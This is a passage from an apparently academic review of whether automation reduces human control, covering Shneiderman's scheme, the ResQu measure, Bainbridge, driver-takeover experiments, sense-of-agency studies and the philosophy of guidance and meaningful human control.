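Finally, people may lack the authority to intervene. *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (Douer and Meyer, 2018) describes a "double bind" in which an operator has a duty but lacks the authority to carry it out. Sometimes, however, engineers take authority away for good reasons. Shneiderman gives the example of pilots who cannot engage reverse thrust until a sensor in the landing gear shows that the plane is on the ground. Other systems prevent train drivers from taking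 curves too fast. Most passengers would welcome these limits, even though they reduce what people can do to a machine.

The third premise is true in many of these cases, but automation did not make all the losses of control inevitable. Boeing, for example, could have described the system in the manual. The strongest support for a general inverse relation between automation and control comes from time and attention. People have no opportunity to intervene when a machine acts in milliseconds, and they have little reason to keep watching one that rarely requires intervention.

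### Automation that makes an intervention more effective

Power steering supplies much of the force that turns the wheels, so a driver can make a tight turn with one hand. Anti-lock brakes rapidly release and reapply the brakes when a wheel is about to lock, which helps her keep steering while she brakes hard. Both devices reduce her control if control is a share of the work, but they can increase it if control is the capacity to intervene, because the same movement of her hand or foot now achieves more.

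The braking example shows how large the effect could be. Suppose that, on a wet road, the car could slow by only 5 metres per second each second without an automatic braking aid, and by 7 with it. Without the aid, the car would need 90 metres to stop, which would leave the driver one second to react. With the aid, she would have about 1.9 seconds, so automating more of the braking would nearly double the time she has to intervene.

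A defender of the inverse relation could reply that these devices are not really automation, because the driver still has to turn the wheel and press the pedal. This is a reasonable reply about power steering, but it is less convincing about anti-lock brakes, which do the pumping that drivers once did themselves. It doesn't work for the thermostat, another of Shneiderman's examples. A thermostat keeps a house warm while everyone is asleep, and a resident can change the temperature for the next eight hours by touching it once. Someone who feeds a stove by hand does far more of the work and has much less control over the temperature overnight.

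Shneiderman sorts such cases along his two axes and illustrates the four combinations with designs for a pump that gives hospital patients pain medication.

| | Low automation | High automation |
|---|---|---|
| High human control | Bicycles and pianos. The patient squeezes a trigger for a dose, and the pump then refuses further doses for several minutes. | Phone cameras and lifts. The patient squeezes a trigger, and software chooses a suitable dose while a control centre watches hundreds of pumps. |
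| Low human control | Clocks, mousetraps and land mines. A drip delivers a fixed amount. | Airbags and pacemakers. Software chooses the doses from sensor readings and the time of day. |

The phone camera is probably his best example of high automation with high control. It sets the focus and exposure and compensates for shaking hands, and the user sees the result before taking the picture. If the camera focuses on a bush instead of the person behind it, the user can refocus by touching the person's face on the screen. The usual obstacles to intervention don't arise, because she has plenty of time and can see what has gone wrong.

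The pump is harder to place in the scheme. In the most advanced design, the patient can still ask for relief, but the software decides how much to give. She may get better relief than from the simple trigger, and she can find out why the pump limits her dose, but it is not clear that she has as much control over the dose itself. The scheme would be more convincing with a way to measure control, and Shneiderman acknowledges that objective measures of both control and autonomy still need research.

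He also describes anti-lock brakes in two ways. In one passage, they are an example of automation that supports human control, because they help drivers keep their grip on a difficult road. In another, he groups them with airbags and pacemakers, which act too quickly for people to intervene. Both descriptions are correct because they concern control over different things. The driver can't control the separate pulses of brake pressure, and partly because she doesn't have to, she has better control over where the car goes. We therefore need to know what a person is supposed to be controlling before we can say whether automation raises or lowers their control.

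Shneiderman places the self-driving cars of 2020 at high automation with inadequate human control, and sets the combination he recommends, high levels of both, as a goal for 2040. He expects that drivers will need to do less, while regional centres supervise thousands of cars and change road speeds with the weather. Automation like this can give one person more control over traffic while leaving another with less control over a car. Someone in a regional centre could slow down a whole motorway, which no driver could do, but could hardly brake for one pedestrian at a zebra crossing. The commuter in the back of the car might have no control at all.

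### A person in the loop who changes almost nothing

A person can have time, attention and full authority to override a machine, and still have very little effect on what happens. Douer and Meyer measure this effect with ResQu, short for "responsibility quantification". They use entropy, a measure of how uncertain an outcome is. A fair coin has an entropy of one bit, and a coin with two heads has an entropy of zero because everyone knows how it will land. In the simplest case, where a machine gives advice and a person decides, the person's share is

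H(Z|Y) / H(Z)

where Z is the final action, Y is the machine's advice and H is entropy. The bottom of the fraction is the uncertainty about the action before anyone knows the machine's advice. The top is the uncertainty that remains once they know it. If the advice settles what will happen, the person's share is 0. If the advice makes no difference to what will happen, her share is 1.

Suppose a machine advises braking half of the time. A person who always follows the advice has a share of 0. If she rejects one piece of advice in a hundred, at the same rate whether the advice is to brake or not, her share is about 0.08. If she rejects one in ten, it is about 0.47.

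Douer and Meyer apply the measure to a simplified weapon system. A machine classifies each object as a target or a non-target, and an operator with her own source of information decides whether to attack. She can override either classification. The machine and the operator each have a "detection sensitivity", the ability to tell targets from non-targets. The model assumes that the operator is perfectly rational and knows how good the machine is.

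If she and the machine's designers want the same things, her share falls below 20 per cent once the machine is more than twice as sensitive as she is, and is close to zero once it is more than three times as sensitive. She still makes the final decision on every attack, but the machine is usually a better judge than she is, so it is rational for her to take its advice.

Her share rises again if she and the designers disagree about how bad each kind of mistake would be. If she is far more worried about killing civilians than they were, the machine will recommend attacks she would not risk, so she will rely on it less, even though it is more sensitive than she is. Douer and Meyer calculate that, with a machine three times as sensitive as the operator, a large disagreement of this kind raises her share from under 10 per cent to between 40 and 50 per cent.

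The measure gives the same result whether the operator has to approve each attack or only has a chance to veto it. These are levels 5 and 6 on Sheridan and Verplank's scale, and the difference would be crucial if she were asleep or had half a second to respond. Douer and Meyer acknowledge that their model ignores time, so it cannot show that approval and veto work equally well in practice.

Douer and Meyer (2019), in *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making*, tested the model on 60 students in Tel Aviv. The students played factory inspectors who accepted or rejected items by judging the length of a rectangle on a screen. Defective items tended to be longer, but the lengths overlapped. A red or green signal showed an automatic classifier's output. Half the students had a hard version and half an easier one, and everyone worked with both an accurate classifier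 and a less accurate one.

In most combinations, the students' share was fairly close to the ideal that the model predicted. The exception was students with the hard task and the accurate classifier, whose share was 46 per cent when it should have been 12 per cent. They overestimated their own ability and too often rejected good advice, so their extra influence made the decisions worse than the classifier's would have been alone. They had up to 30 seconds for each item, so a shortage of time does not explain the mistakes.

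ResQu does not measure control in the interventionist sense. The weapon operator can reverse every decision, so in that sense she has a great deal of control even if her share is close to zero. Frankfurt's driver might likewise reach the bottom of the hill without changing anything. The measure can also give a high score to someone who should not be in charge. An operator who ignored the machine and decided by tossing a coin would have a share of 1.

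Still, the result exposes a weakness in the idea that an override preserves everything that matters. People want an override mainly so that someone can correct the machine's mistakes, which requires recognising them. An operator whose information is much worse than the machine's can reverse any decision, but she has little idea which ones to reverse, so she loses most of her power to improve what the machine does.

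That loss depends on how good the machine is compared with the person, and may have little to do with how many functions the machine performs. A clumsy machine that does nearly everything gives its supervisor plenty to correct. Douer and Meyer also find that people still contribute a good deal when they know something the machine does not. A commuter who hears a siren that her car's sensors have missed may be right to take over, even if the car normally drives better than she does.

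### What is left of the inverse relation

If control means a person's share of the work, the definitional thesis is just that people do less when machines do more. A thermostat refutes the thesis if control means the capacity to intervene, because it regulates the heating automatically and people can still change the setting.

The factual thesis holds in a weaker form. Automation reduces people's ability to intervene when it leaves them with too little time, attention, skill, information or authority and the designers do not make up for the loss. This probably happens often in cars that drive themselves under supervision, but experiments are needed to measure how often and how badly.

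The value thesis depends on a further premise that neither argument supplies. If a pilot cannot engage reverse thrust in mid-air, the passengers have no reason to regret that the pilot has one less way to intervene.

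## 1983 to 2026: Experiments on people who supervise automated systems

Experimenters can test whether automation reduces people's ability to intervene by handing part of a job to a machine, making the machine fail and seeing how well people cope. In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) explained why they might cope badly. Engineers automate the parts of a job they know how to automate and leave the rest to the operator, usually including the rare emergencies. An operator who seldom controls the process then has to rescue it when something has gone wrong, which takes more skill than running it on an ordinary day.

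### Bainbridge's ironies

Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, wrote mainly about industrial plants and partly about aircraft. Experienced plant operators can move a process to a new setting with very few actions, and its output settles quickly, while beginners overshoot, correct themselves and overshoot again. Physical skills fade without use, so an expert who has spent years watching a machine may perform like a beginner when it fails. Bainbridge added that many of the people then monitoring automated plants had once run them by hand, and that their successors would not have those skills.

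Operators also need to know what the process has been doing. In manually controlled plants, they sometimes came in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. A person who has to take over quickly from a machine doesn't have that time, and so has to make decisions with very little information.

Citing vigilance research from 1950, Bainbridge also argued that even highly motivated people cannot pay attention for more than about half an hour to a display on which very little happens. An alarm can monitor the system instead, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm breaks. Making operators keep a log does not help much, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

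Even an alert operator may be unable to judge the machine's decisions. If a company installs a computer because it decides faster and weighs more factors than a person can, no person can check its decisions as they happen. Bainbridge called checking them "an impossible task". The weapon operator in Douer and Meyer's later work had the same weakness.

Bainbridge ran no experiment, and some of her evidence is anecdotal, such as her report of an automated plant where managers had to be present at night to stop the operators from switching the process to manual. But her remedies matter as much as her complaints to the question of whether control shrinks as automation grows. She suggested that operators take manual control for a short period in every shift, or practise on simulators if that is impossible. She wanted automatic systems to fail obviously, and computers to decide at a pace and by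 methods that operators can follow, even if this reduces efficiency. If these measures work, operators lose skill and attention only when designers and managers fail to adopt them.

She did not think they would always work. Nobody can simulate an unforeseen fault, and some failures develop within seconds. She argued that these fast failures require a reliable automatic response, and that engineers should not build the process if they cannot provide one and the consequences of failure are unacceptable. She also pointed out that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need human intervention, may need the most spending on human training.

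### What happens when the automation breaks down

More automation is supposed to improve results while it works and make them worse when it fails. Researchers call this trade-off, which worried Bainbridge, the lumberjack effect, because taller trees fall harder. *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, by Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, defends the main evidence for it, a 2014 meta-analysis of 18 experiments by three of them and another colleague.

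Each of the 18 experiments compared at least two degrees of automation. A system counted as more automated if it did more of the work at one stage or also took over a later one, such as choosing an action as well as analysing information. The meta-analysts ranked the conditions in each experiment by degree of automation and by results, then used Kendall's tau to measure how well the two rankings agreed. Tau runs from −1 for exactly opposite rankings to +1 for identical ones.

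While the automation worked, performance rose with the degree of automation (+0.51, from 16 studies). When it broke down completely and people had to do the job by hand, those who had worked with more automation did worse (−0.34, from nine studies). They also tended to have less situation awareness, meaning knowledge of what the system was doing and what it would do next (−0.29, from 11 studies). This last result is less certain, since four of the 11 studies found no change and two found an improvement.

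The losses were much larger when the machine started to choose actions. In six experiments that compared systems with and without this ability, the degree of automation had a correlation of +0.68 with routine performance and −0.90 with performance after a breakdown. The exact figures could easily change because there are so few studies. A plausible explanation is that operators who get good information from a machine must still follow events to decide what to do, but can stop following them once the machine makes the decisions. Counting automated functions would miss this difference, because analysis and choice would each count as one function.

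These results support the factual thesis better than anything in Bainbridge's article, but they come from laboratory tasks, and all but four of the experiments used students. Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, therefore tested the effect on expert operators in a full simulator of a nuclear control room. Software guided the crews through test procedures with varying degrees of automation. According to Wickens and colleagues' summary, crews with more automation did no worse than the others when a valve failed to close, and they did better on one measure of situation awareness.

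Wickens and colleagues reply that the valve was part of the plant. The software that guided the crews never failed, so the study did not test what happens when people lose the automation they rely on. They also note that the crews' own ratings suggested that more automation left them further out of the loop, and that the study may have had too few crews to detect a difference in performance. They concede that the 2014 data did not include real operators in complex workplaces, and say it is an open question whether the effect extends to such places.

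Both kinds of failure matter for control, though the point about the valve is a good one. A commuter may have to intervene because her car's software has misread the road, or because a tyre has burst while the software is working correctly. More automation could make her worse at handling the software's mistake but better at handling the burst tyre.

### Seconds to take over a car

In *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (2019), Zhang, de Winter and colleagues collected 520 average takeover times from 129 studies with 4,556 participants. Takeover time ran from the car's request to take over, or from a critical event on the road, until the driver braked, steered or pressed a button. The mean of these averages was 2.72 seconds, and they ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. Five of the studies used real cars, and nearly all the others used simulators.

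In many of these studies, the experimenters changed one condition and kept the rest the same. The statistically significant effects were as follows.

| Change in conditions | Effect on the mean takeover time |
|---|---|
| More time available before the automation reaches its limit | 1.35 seconds slower |
| The driver is holding a device such as a phone | 1.33 seconds slower |
| The driver is doing a visual task with her hands free | 0.29 seconds slower |
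| The car issues a request to take over | 0.58 seconds faster |
| The driver is taking over for the second time | 1.00 second faster |

The 2.72-second average is longer than the 1.9 seconds that the driver had in the braking example, but it isn't necessarily the fastest that people can take over. The first row of the table shows that drivers with more time took longer, presumably because they saw no need to hurry. In one study that Zhang and colleagues mention, drivers took an average of 19.8 seconds after the start of a 60-second countdown, and most of them could surely have taken over sooner. Takeover times reflect motivation as well as ability, and Zhang and colleagues ask future researchers to separate the two.

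Drivers took longer to respond in cars at level 3 and above (an average of 2.80 seconds) than in cars at level 2 (2.14 seconds). The difference remained after the researchers adjusted for urgency, warnings and distractions, so it fits the inverse relation. In the same model, however, the level of automation had a smaller effect than the urgency of the situation or a handheld device, and a smaller effect than an audible warning, which manufacturers can add.

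The meta-analysis cannot show how much drivers lose by handing over the driving, because every takeover in it starts with the automation switched on. Measuring that loss requires a comparison with manual driving. Tiebosch describes a 2016 experiment in which drivers avoided unexpected obstacles less well when the car had been steering than when they had been steering themselves. They also looked further ahead when the car was steering. In a 2018 experiment, drivers of partly automated cars did worse at avoiding accidents even though their hands were on the wheel and their eyes were on the road, so a camera that checks whether drivers are facing forwards would presumably not have detected a problem.

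Other reviewers are less pessimistic. According to *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* (2026), reviews of computer models of takeovers conclude that drivers respond to takeovers much as they respond to emergencies in manual driving. Vasta and Biondi (2025), in *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement*, describe earlier research on attention as mixed. Some experimenters found that drivers looked away from the road much more often with partial automation, while others found about the same mental workload as in manual driving.

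Martens and Zhang (2020), in *Transition from automated to manual driving*, stress that the meta-analysis measured how fast people took over, not how well. They add that some individuals can be far slower than the average, and that collisions come from these outliers. Conditions that raised the mean takeover time also tended to raise the standard deviation (the correlation was 0.82). A system that allows just enough time for the average driver would therefore give many drivers too little.

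The newest studies pay more attention to how well drivers take over. *Exploring the Temporal Design of Olfactory-Auditory Takeover Reminders* (2026) studies the use of a scent to prepare drivers for an audible reminder to take over. It cites evidence that drivers can respond quickly and still steer or brake poorly, and that long automated drives, especially monotonous ones, make people sleepier. For *Adaptive Bounded-Rationality Modeling of Early-Stage Takeover in Shared-Control Driving* (2026), researchers fitted sensors to the pedals and steering wheel of a full-scale simulator and recorded the first few seconds after people resumed manual control. Those seconds are dangerous because the driver is already controlling the car while her state of mind is changing quickly.

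In a simulator, researchers can stage the same emergency for everyone, but nobody can die, which may change how people behave. *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* uses records of ordinary driving instead. On real roads, people in level 2 cars often take over without any request from the car, so researchers have no obvious starting point for measuring reaction time. The study times the driver's first action relative to when the automation disengaged. Such records show what people do in traffic, but they are less useful for finding out how fast people could have reacted, because nobody knows when each driver noticed the need to act.

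### Feeling in control

Psychologists have also studied whether automation makes people feel less in control. They call the feeling of causing what happens the "sense of agency". In *Sense of Control in Supervision Tasks of Automated Systems* (2012), Berberian, Le Blaye and colleagues hoped this concept would help explain why people who supervise machines so often lose track of what the machines are doing.

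The simplest way to measure the sense of agency is a questionnaire asking people how much control they felt they had. The answers are direct but open to bias. An indirect method uses people's estimates of time intervals. Suppose a woman presses a key and hears a tone a quarter of a second later. If she feels that she caused the tone, she will tend to judge the gap as shorter than it was, an effect called intentional binding. Experimenters vary the real gap, ask for estimates and treat a shorter estimate as a sign of a stronger sense of agency.

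Neither method measures whether a person can change anything. Berberian and colleagues describe an experiment in which participants watched themselves in a mirror while a person hidden behind them put their own arms where the participants' arms would normally be and made a series of movements. Participants who heard the instruction for each movement in advance felt more agency over the movements, although they had made none of them.

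In another 2012 study with Berberian as first author, which Tiebosch discusses at length, participants had to resolve conflicts between aircraft routes. They chose a new heading, entered it with a scroll wheel and pressed a key to execute it. The experimenters automated the choice, then the choice and the entry, and finally the whole procedure. Participants' sense of agency, meaning their feeling of control, fell clearly as automation rose, on both the questionnaire and the time measure.

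But in a small preliminary study, Berberian's group had found that how much control people felt over a partly automated robot depended on both their share of the authority over its movements and how well they did. Participants guided the robot around obstacles on a screen with 30, 50 or 70 per cent of the authority. If automation reduces a person's authority but improves her results, the first change lowers her feeling of control and the second raises it.

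Several experiments that Tiebosch reviews suggest that better results can outweigh the loss of direct control in people's sense of agency. In 2015, Wen and colleagues asked people to move a dot on a screen with keyboard buttons. In the assisted version, the computer improved performance by ignoring many of their commands, and participants generally reported more agency with this help. Inoue and colleagues got a similar result in 2017 even after telling participants about the assistance, so people were not simply mistaking the computer's work for their own. In a 2021 driving task, Wen and colleagues found that automatic deceleration could improve driving without the expected loss of agency if drivers could predict it. Ueda and colleagues, also in 2021, had people follow a moving target with a joystick and found that agency rose with the level of automation.

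Aoyagi and colleagues (2021) used virtual reality to halve the errors that people saw in their own movements. Participants felt more agency over the object they were moving, even though the display no longer showed where their hands were. Tiebosch counts this among the cases in which a system that serves a person's intentions raises her sense of agency. It is at least as good an example of people feeling more in control without having more control, since the experimenters had corrected only what participants saw.

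Tiebosch concludes that agency depends mainly on whether a machine acts in line with a person's intentions, and much less on how much the machine does. On this reading, agency fell in the aircraft experiment because the automation also took away the participants' decisions. Tiebosch suggests they would have kept more agency if the computer had recommended headings for them to approve, reject or change. Tiebosch also presents the results as support for tracking, the condition that a machine's behaviour should vary with the relevant human reasons.

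This is a reasonable hypothesis, but the evidence for it is weaker than Tiebosch suggests. Most of the assisted participants both got what they intended and performed better, and people report more agency when they do well, even if they know someone manipulated their performance. To separate the two explanations, an experimenter would need a machine that follows a person's intentions and fails, or one that succeeds at something the person didn't intend.

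Tiebosch also explains several contrary results after the fact. Yun and colleagues found in 2018 that automated steering lowered drivers' agency. Tiebosch replies that the steering conflicted with experienced drivers' detailed intentions, but points to only one participant without a driving licence who felt more agency with the automation on. When operators of construction machinery felt less agency with a system that pursued a goal for them, Tiebosch suggests that the system had probably misread their goals. This may be right, but if a high rating shows that a machine followed someone's intentions and a low rating shows that it did not, no rating could count against the theory. To test the theory, researchers would have to measure separately how well the machine's behaviour matched the person's intentions.

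### Sharing the wheel or trading it

*Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control*, published in May 2026, reports an experiment that measured both what drivers did and what they felt. The 24 participants were aged 23 to 36, and most were students or academics at TU Delft. They sat in a stationary simulator with a virtual-reality headset and a steering wheel that could push back. Their car drove at a fixed 50 km/h along a two-lane country road, where they had to overtake slower vehicles despite oncoming traffic. They could steer but could not use the pedals.

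Each participant drove once without automation and eight times with it. In every automated run, the car steered towards a motorcyclist without warning, as if it had failed to detect him, and would have hit him unless the driver intervened. The researchers had told participants that the system was still in development and might cause collisions.

In four of these runs, the driver and the software both applied force to the wheel at once, an arrangement known as haptic shared control. In the other four, they traded control. If the driver turned the wheel with more than a slight force (0.2 newton metres), the software stopped steering completely. It started to take over again once she had relaxed for more than a second.

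Drivers who shared control reacted to the failure about 1.3 standard deviations sooner. They intervened more often and used less peak force on the wheel. They also stayed further from a collision, with their shortest time to impact longer by about a third of a standard deviation. The researchers found no clear difference in how smoothly the car moved or in how much the driver and the software steered against each other.

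Some of the gap in reaction times may come from how the researchers measured them. Under shared control, a reaction began when the driver's force conflicted with the software's, but under traded control it began when she gained authority over the wheel. The time to collision doesn't have this problem, because the researchers calculated it the same way for both.

Both arrangements are level 2 automation, and the software made the same mistake in both, but how well people corrected it depended on the design of the steering. This is the best reason in these experiments to doubt that a given amount of automation must reduce control by a given amount. A defender of the inverse relation could reply that the shared system was less automated because it left more of the steering to the driver, in which case the result fits the inverse relation. The experiment cannot settle this, because the researchers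 did not set out to hold the driver's share of the work constant. But no experiment on two steering systems, or on the students and simulators of the 2014 meta-analysis, could prove that every design must reduce control, because the proof would have to cover designs that nobody has built yet.

After each run, participants rated their experience from 1 to 10. They rated shared control higher for having enough control, understanding the car, working together with it, safety, and trust. These comparisons were exploratory, and the researchers did not correct for the number of tests they ran, so another experiment would need to confirm them. In written answers, drivers said they felt in control when they could easily override the car and always had access to the wheel, and less in control when the steering forces opposed what they wanted to do.

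The researchers had also predicted 15 links between behaviour and feelings, and confirmed only one. The more a driver and the software pushed against each other, the less she felt that the car understood her. But the car was following a path that the researchers had recorded beforehand, and it never adapted to anyone. A well-tuned steering wheel can apparently make people feel understood by a machine that doesn't respond to their intentions. This is a problem for anyone who uses such feelings as evidence that a machine responds to human reasons.

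The researchers also expected drivers who reacted quickly to feel more in control, but those who reacted slowly gave the higher ratings. One explanation is that people who feel in control become complacent and notice the danger late. The researchers doubt this because shared control produced both faster reactions and higher ratings. But slow reactions were still linked to high ratings after they allowed for the type of steering, so drivers could have become complacent within each type. The researchers suggest instead that drivers who react late feel more in control because they have to make larger corrections, which would mean that a driver could feel most in control just after nearly hitting someone.

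The study was small, and its drivers spent only about 14 minutes in the experimental runs. Because every run included a failure, they were probably more alert than a commuter who hasn't seen one for a year. The study also tested only a case in which the human could see what the software had missed. The researchers want to study the reverse, such as a vehicle in the driver's blind spot that only the car has detected.

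Drivers rated their own responsibility fairly highly in both modes. The researchers had told them beforehand that they remained fully responsible for what the car did, and this seems to have been enough to make them feel responsible, whether or not the steering let them prevent a crash.

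## 1998 to 2018: From theories of moral responsibility to machines that respond to human reasons

Telling drivers that they are responsible for a car, as the Delft experimenters did, does not make it fair to blame them. Most philosophers think that fair blame requires control, but they disagree about which kind. Some defend a kind that does not include the power to act differently. Their theories were about people, but in 2018 two philosophers at TU Delft used them to build a theory of control over machines.

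### A man who could not have done otherwise

People often excuse themselves by saying "I had no choice" or "I couldn't help it". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility and the Principle of Alternative Possibilities* (2020) treats these excuses as appeals to the principle that people are morally responsible for an action only if they could have acted differently.

Harry Frankfurt attacked the principle in *Alternate Possibilities and Moral Responsibility* (1969), nine years before he described the coasting driver. In his main example, a man called Black wants Jones to decide on a particular action. Black prefers not to reveal his intentions, so he watches and intervenes only if Jones is about to decide on anything else. He would then force the decision with a threat, a potion, hypnosis or direct manipulation of Jones's brain. Frankfurt suggests that Black might predict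 the decision from a twitch that always crosses Jones's face before he chooses one option and never before he chooses the other. Jones decides for his own reasons to do what Black wants, so Black does nothing.

Jones could not have done otherwise, but Frankfurt thinks it would be unreasonable to excuse him, because he acted just as he would have without Black. Frankfurt concludes that coercion excuses people only when it explains why they acted. A man who panics at a threat, and forgets that he had already decided to do what it demands, has an excuse. A man who hears the same threat but acts only on his earlier decision does not, even if he would have given in to the threat.

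Philosophers still argue about the example. One objection is that Jones did have an alternative, since his face could have twitched differently. In *Responsibility and Self-Expression* (1999), John Martin Fischer calls this a "flicker of freedom". He finds it incredible that the possibility of an involuntary twitch could make a man responsible if he otherwise would not be.

A more serious objection is a dilemma. If the twitch does not guarantee what Jones will decide, he can still begin to choose something else. If it does, earlier causes settle his decision, and anyone who thinks determinism rules out responsibility will deny that he is responsible. In *The Frankfurt-Style Cases*, Fischer (2012) replies with the more modest conclusion that if Jones is not responsible, his lack of alternatives is not the reason. He admits that every step of his argument is contentious, and reports that some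 journals have stopped accepting articles on the subject. Even some compatibilists, who think people can be responsible in a deterministic world, reject Frankfurt's strategy. *Freedom, Foreknowledge, and the Principle of Alternate Possibilities*, written by a compatibilist, calls it a bad one.

A theory of control that relies on Frankfurt's example starts from a disputed premise. The example still makes it plausible that responsibility depends on how an action came about, not only on whether the person could have prevented it.

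### Steering right in a car that cannot turn left

In *Responsibility and Control* (1982), Fischer wrote that a person can agree with Frankfurt "that responsibility need not require control". He later decided that responsibility does require control, but of a different kind.

Fischer (1997), in *Responsibility, Control, and Omissions*, uses two cars to distinguish guidance control from regulative control. The first car works properly, and its driver turns right but could have turned left. She has guidance control because she actually guides the car, and regulative control because she has the power to guide it somewhere else. The second car has a hidden steering fault that would send it right if she tried to turn any other way. She steers right without trying to go elsewhere, so the fault never affects the steering, and she has guidance control but not regulative control. Fischer adds that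 a driving-school car with dual controls would show the same thing. The learner turns right, and the instructor would have made the car turn right if the learner had shown any inclination to go elsewhere.

Under the interventionist conception, the driver of the second car has little control, because nothing she can do will change its direction. But she still turns the wheel, which turns the car. Guidance control does not require that she have alternatives, but it does require an actual chain of causes that runs through her own decision.

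This makes guidance control harder to apply to automation than it may seem. In the supervised car, the software drives, as the learner does, and the commuter supervises, as the instructor does. If guidance control belongs to whoever is steering, then by analogy with Fischer's example the software has it, if anything does, and the commuter has only an override. Frankfurt's coasting driver guides his car in a different sense, by being ready to step in. Anyone who wants to give people guidance control over an automated car has to explain how the software's steering can count as theirs.

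The power to affect events still matters in Fischer's theory. In another of his examples, John sees a child struggling in the sea and walks on because he can't be bothered to help. Unknown to him, the child will drown a second later, before anyone could get there. Fischer thinks that John may be responsible for not trying to save the child, but not for failing to save it. He says John lacks guidance control of the failure because the child's death does not depend on how John moves.

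The example matters for people who supervise machines because they mostly go wrong by failing to act. Suppose a commuter is supervising a self-driving car when a pedestrian steps out too late for any driver to stop. She sees him but doesn't bother to brake. On Fischer's view, she is to blame for not trying to stop, but not for the death.

### Recognising reasons and reacting to them

Fischer and Mark Ravizza published their full theory in *Responsibility and Control* (1998). They hold that a person has guidance control of an action if it comes from her own, moderately reasons-responsive mechanism. The mechanism is whatever process actually leads to the action, such as ordinary deliberation. To test whether it responds to reasons, one imagines the same process operating when the person has different reasons, and asks what she would do. Jones passes because his own deliberation would have led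 him elsewhere if he had had good reason to go. Black's potion would have stopped him, but it would have been a different mechanism.

A person who is strongly responsive to reasons would recognise any sufficient reason to act differently and act on it. Requiring this for moral responsibility is too strict, because it would excuse everyone who knows what is right but is too weak-willed to do it. A weakly responsive person would act differently for a sufficient reason in at least one possible situation, but Fischer and Ravizza think responsibility requires more than that.

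Moderate responsiveness sets a higher standard for recognising reasons (receptivity) than for acting on them (reactivity). The person must recognise reasons, including some moral ones, in a pattern that an outsider who knew her values and beliefs could understand. But she only has to act on one sufficient reason to do otherwise, in one possible situation.

Coates and Swenson (2012), in *Reasons-responsiveness and degrees of responsibility*, illustrate both parts. Eric sees a price of $1,000 as a reason not to buy a Super Bowl ticket, but not a price of $1,001 or $5,000, so his recognition of reasons lacks the right pattern. Marcia, who is depressed, breaks a promise to collect a friend from the airport. She knew that she ought to go, and she would have left her flat for a million dollars or to escape a fire. She therefore meets the standard and is responsible, though Coates and Swenson think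 she is less to blame than someone who stayed at home to watch a film.

The mechanism must also be the person's own, or she could be responsible for what a hypnotist or brainwasher made her do. In the chapter *Taking Responsibility*, Fischer and Ravizza say that a mechanism becomes someone's own partly through a process of taking responsibility for it. Fischer (2006), in *The Free Will Revolution (Continued)*, describes this as a gradual part of moral education. A child typically learns that her choices affect the world and that other people may fairly praise or blame her for the effects. These beliefs must be appropriately based on her evidence. Ownership therefore depends on a person's history and how she sees herself, as well as how her mind works today.

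### Why a button was not enough

The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from a debate about weapons that, once switched on, select and attack targets without further human intervention. Abbink and colleagues credit the British campaign group Article 36, which began circulating papers on the subject in 2013. The group wanted international law to require meaningful human control over individual attacks.

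Campaigners against weapons under no human control asked for "meaningful" human control because they thought some kinds of human control were worthless. In a 2016 formulation that Abbink and colleagues quote, Roff and Moyes said that a person who simply presses a "fire" button when a computer indicates, without understanding the situation, does not have control in any substantive sense. Yet that person can prevent every attack by not pressing the button. The phrase was therefore partly a protest against treating the power to intervene as enough for control, but it did not imply that people could do without that power.

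Many governments liked the phrase "meaningful human control", and Abbink and colleagues suggest three reasons. It allowed for some autonomous functions in weapons, people without technical training could understand it, and diplomats could use it without first agreeing on what "autonomy" meant. But neither governments nor engineers had a detailed theory of what the phrase required. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven tried to supply one in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018).

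They started from guidance control, without endorsing it as a theory of responsibility. Some philosophers think responsible people have a special power to escape the influence of causes. Machines presumably lack this power, so on that view human responsibility may disappear whenever a machine makes a decision. Compatibilists require only that the process behind an action has the right features, and a process that includes a machine might have them.

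Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven include the machine by drawing on the idea that a person's mind can extend into the things she uses. They treat an autonomous weapon as part of the mechanism through which people decide and act. Fischer's example of the driving-school car lacks this step. If the software is part of the commuter's mechanism, or the manufacturer's, its steering may count as theirs. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven then adapt both of Fischer and Ravizza's conditions, turning reasons-responsiveness into tracking and ownership into tracing.

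### Tracking the world and people's reasons

The word "tracking" comes from the philosopher Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven explain it with a Wimbledon final. A viewer goes to make coffee while Federer is close to beating Nadal. Rain stops play, and the BBC shows the previous year's final, which Federer also won. The viewer comes back, sees Federer serving for the match, turns off the television and concludes that he is the new champion. Play resumes later, and he does win. The viewer's belief is true and well grounded, but it isn't knowledge, because the viewer would have believed the same thing if Federer had lost.

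Nozick requires a belief to be true and also to vary with the facts to count as knowledge. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven apply the second requirement to a military system that reports whether there are children at a target.

1. If there were no children, the system would not report any.
2. If there were children, the system would report them.

These are subjunctive conditionals, which concern what would happen in other circumstances. A weapon that has never encountered a child has never failed to detect one, but that is no evidence of whether it meets the second condition.

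A weapon must also meet the tracking condition, which requires a system to be demonstrably responsive to the human moral reasons relevant in the circumstances, however many devices stand between a person and the final effect. If the people at the target are young men carrying explosives and not children, for example, the commander may have a reason to attack that she did not have before, and the system should change its behavior accordingly.

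A system can perform well and still track the wrong thing. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe an image classifier that distinguished wolves from huskies by the snow in the background, since most of its pictures of wolves had been taken in snow. It would have labelled a husky in the snow a wolf. In the same way, a car might stop for people at zebra crossings only because it had learned to stop at the stripes, and drive on when someone crossed a few metres away.

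A system can track moral reasons without understanding morality, just as a thermometer tracks temperature without understanding heat. A car, for example, can track the reason to spare pedestrians without caring about them. But whether a system tracks something can depend on who is using it. A fuel gauge that always reads ten per cent too high tracks the fuel level for a crew that knows about the error, but not for a new crew that doesn't.

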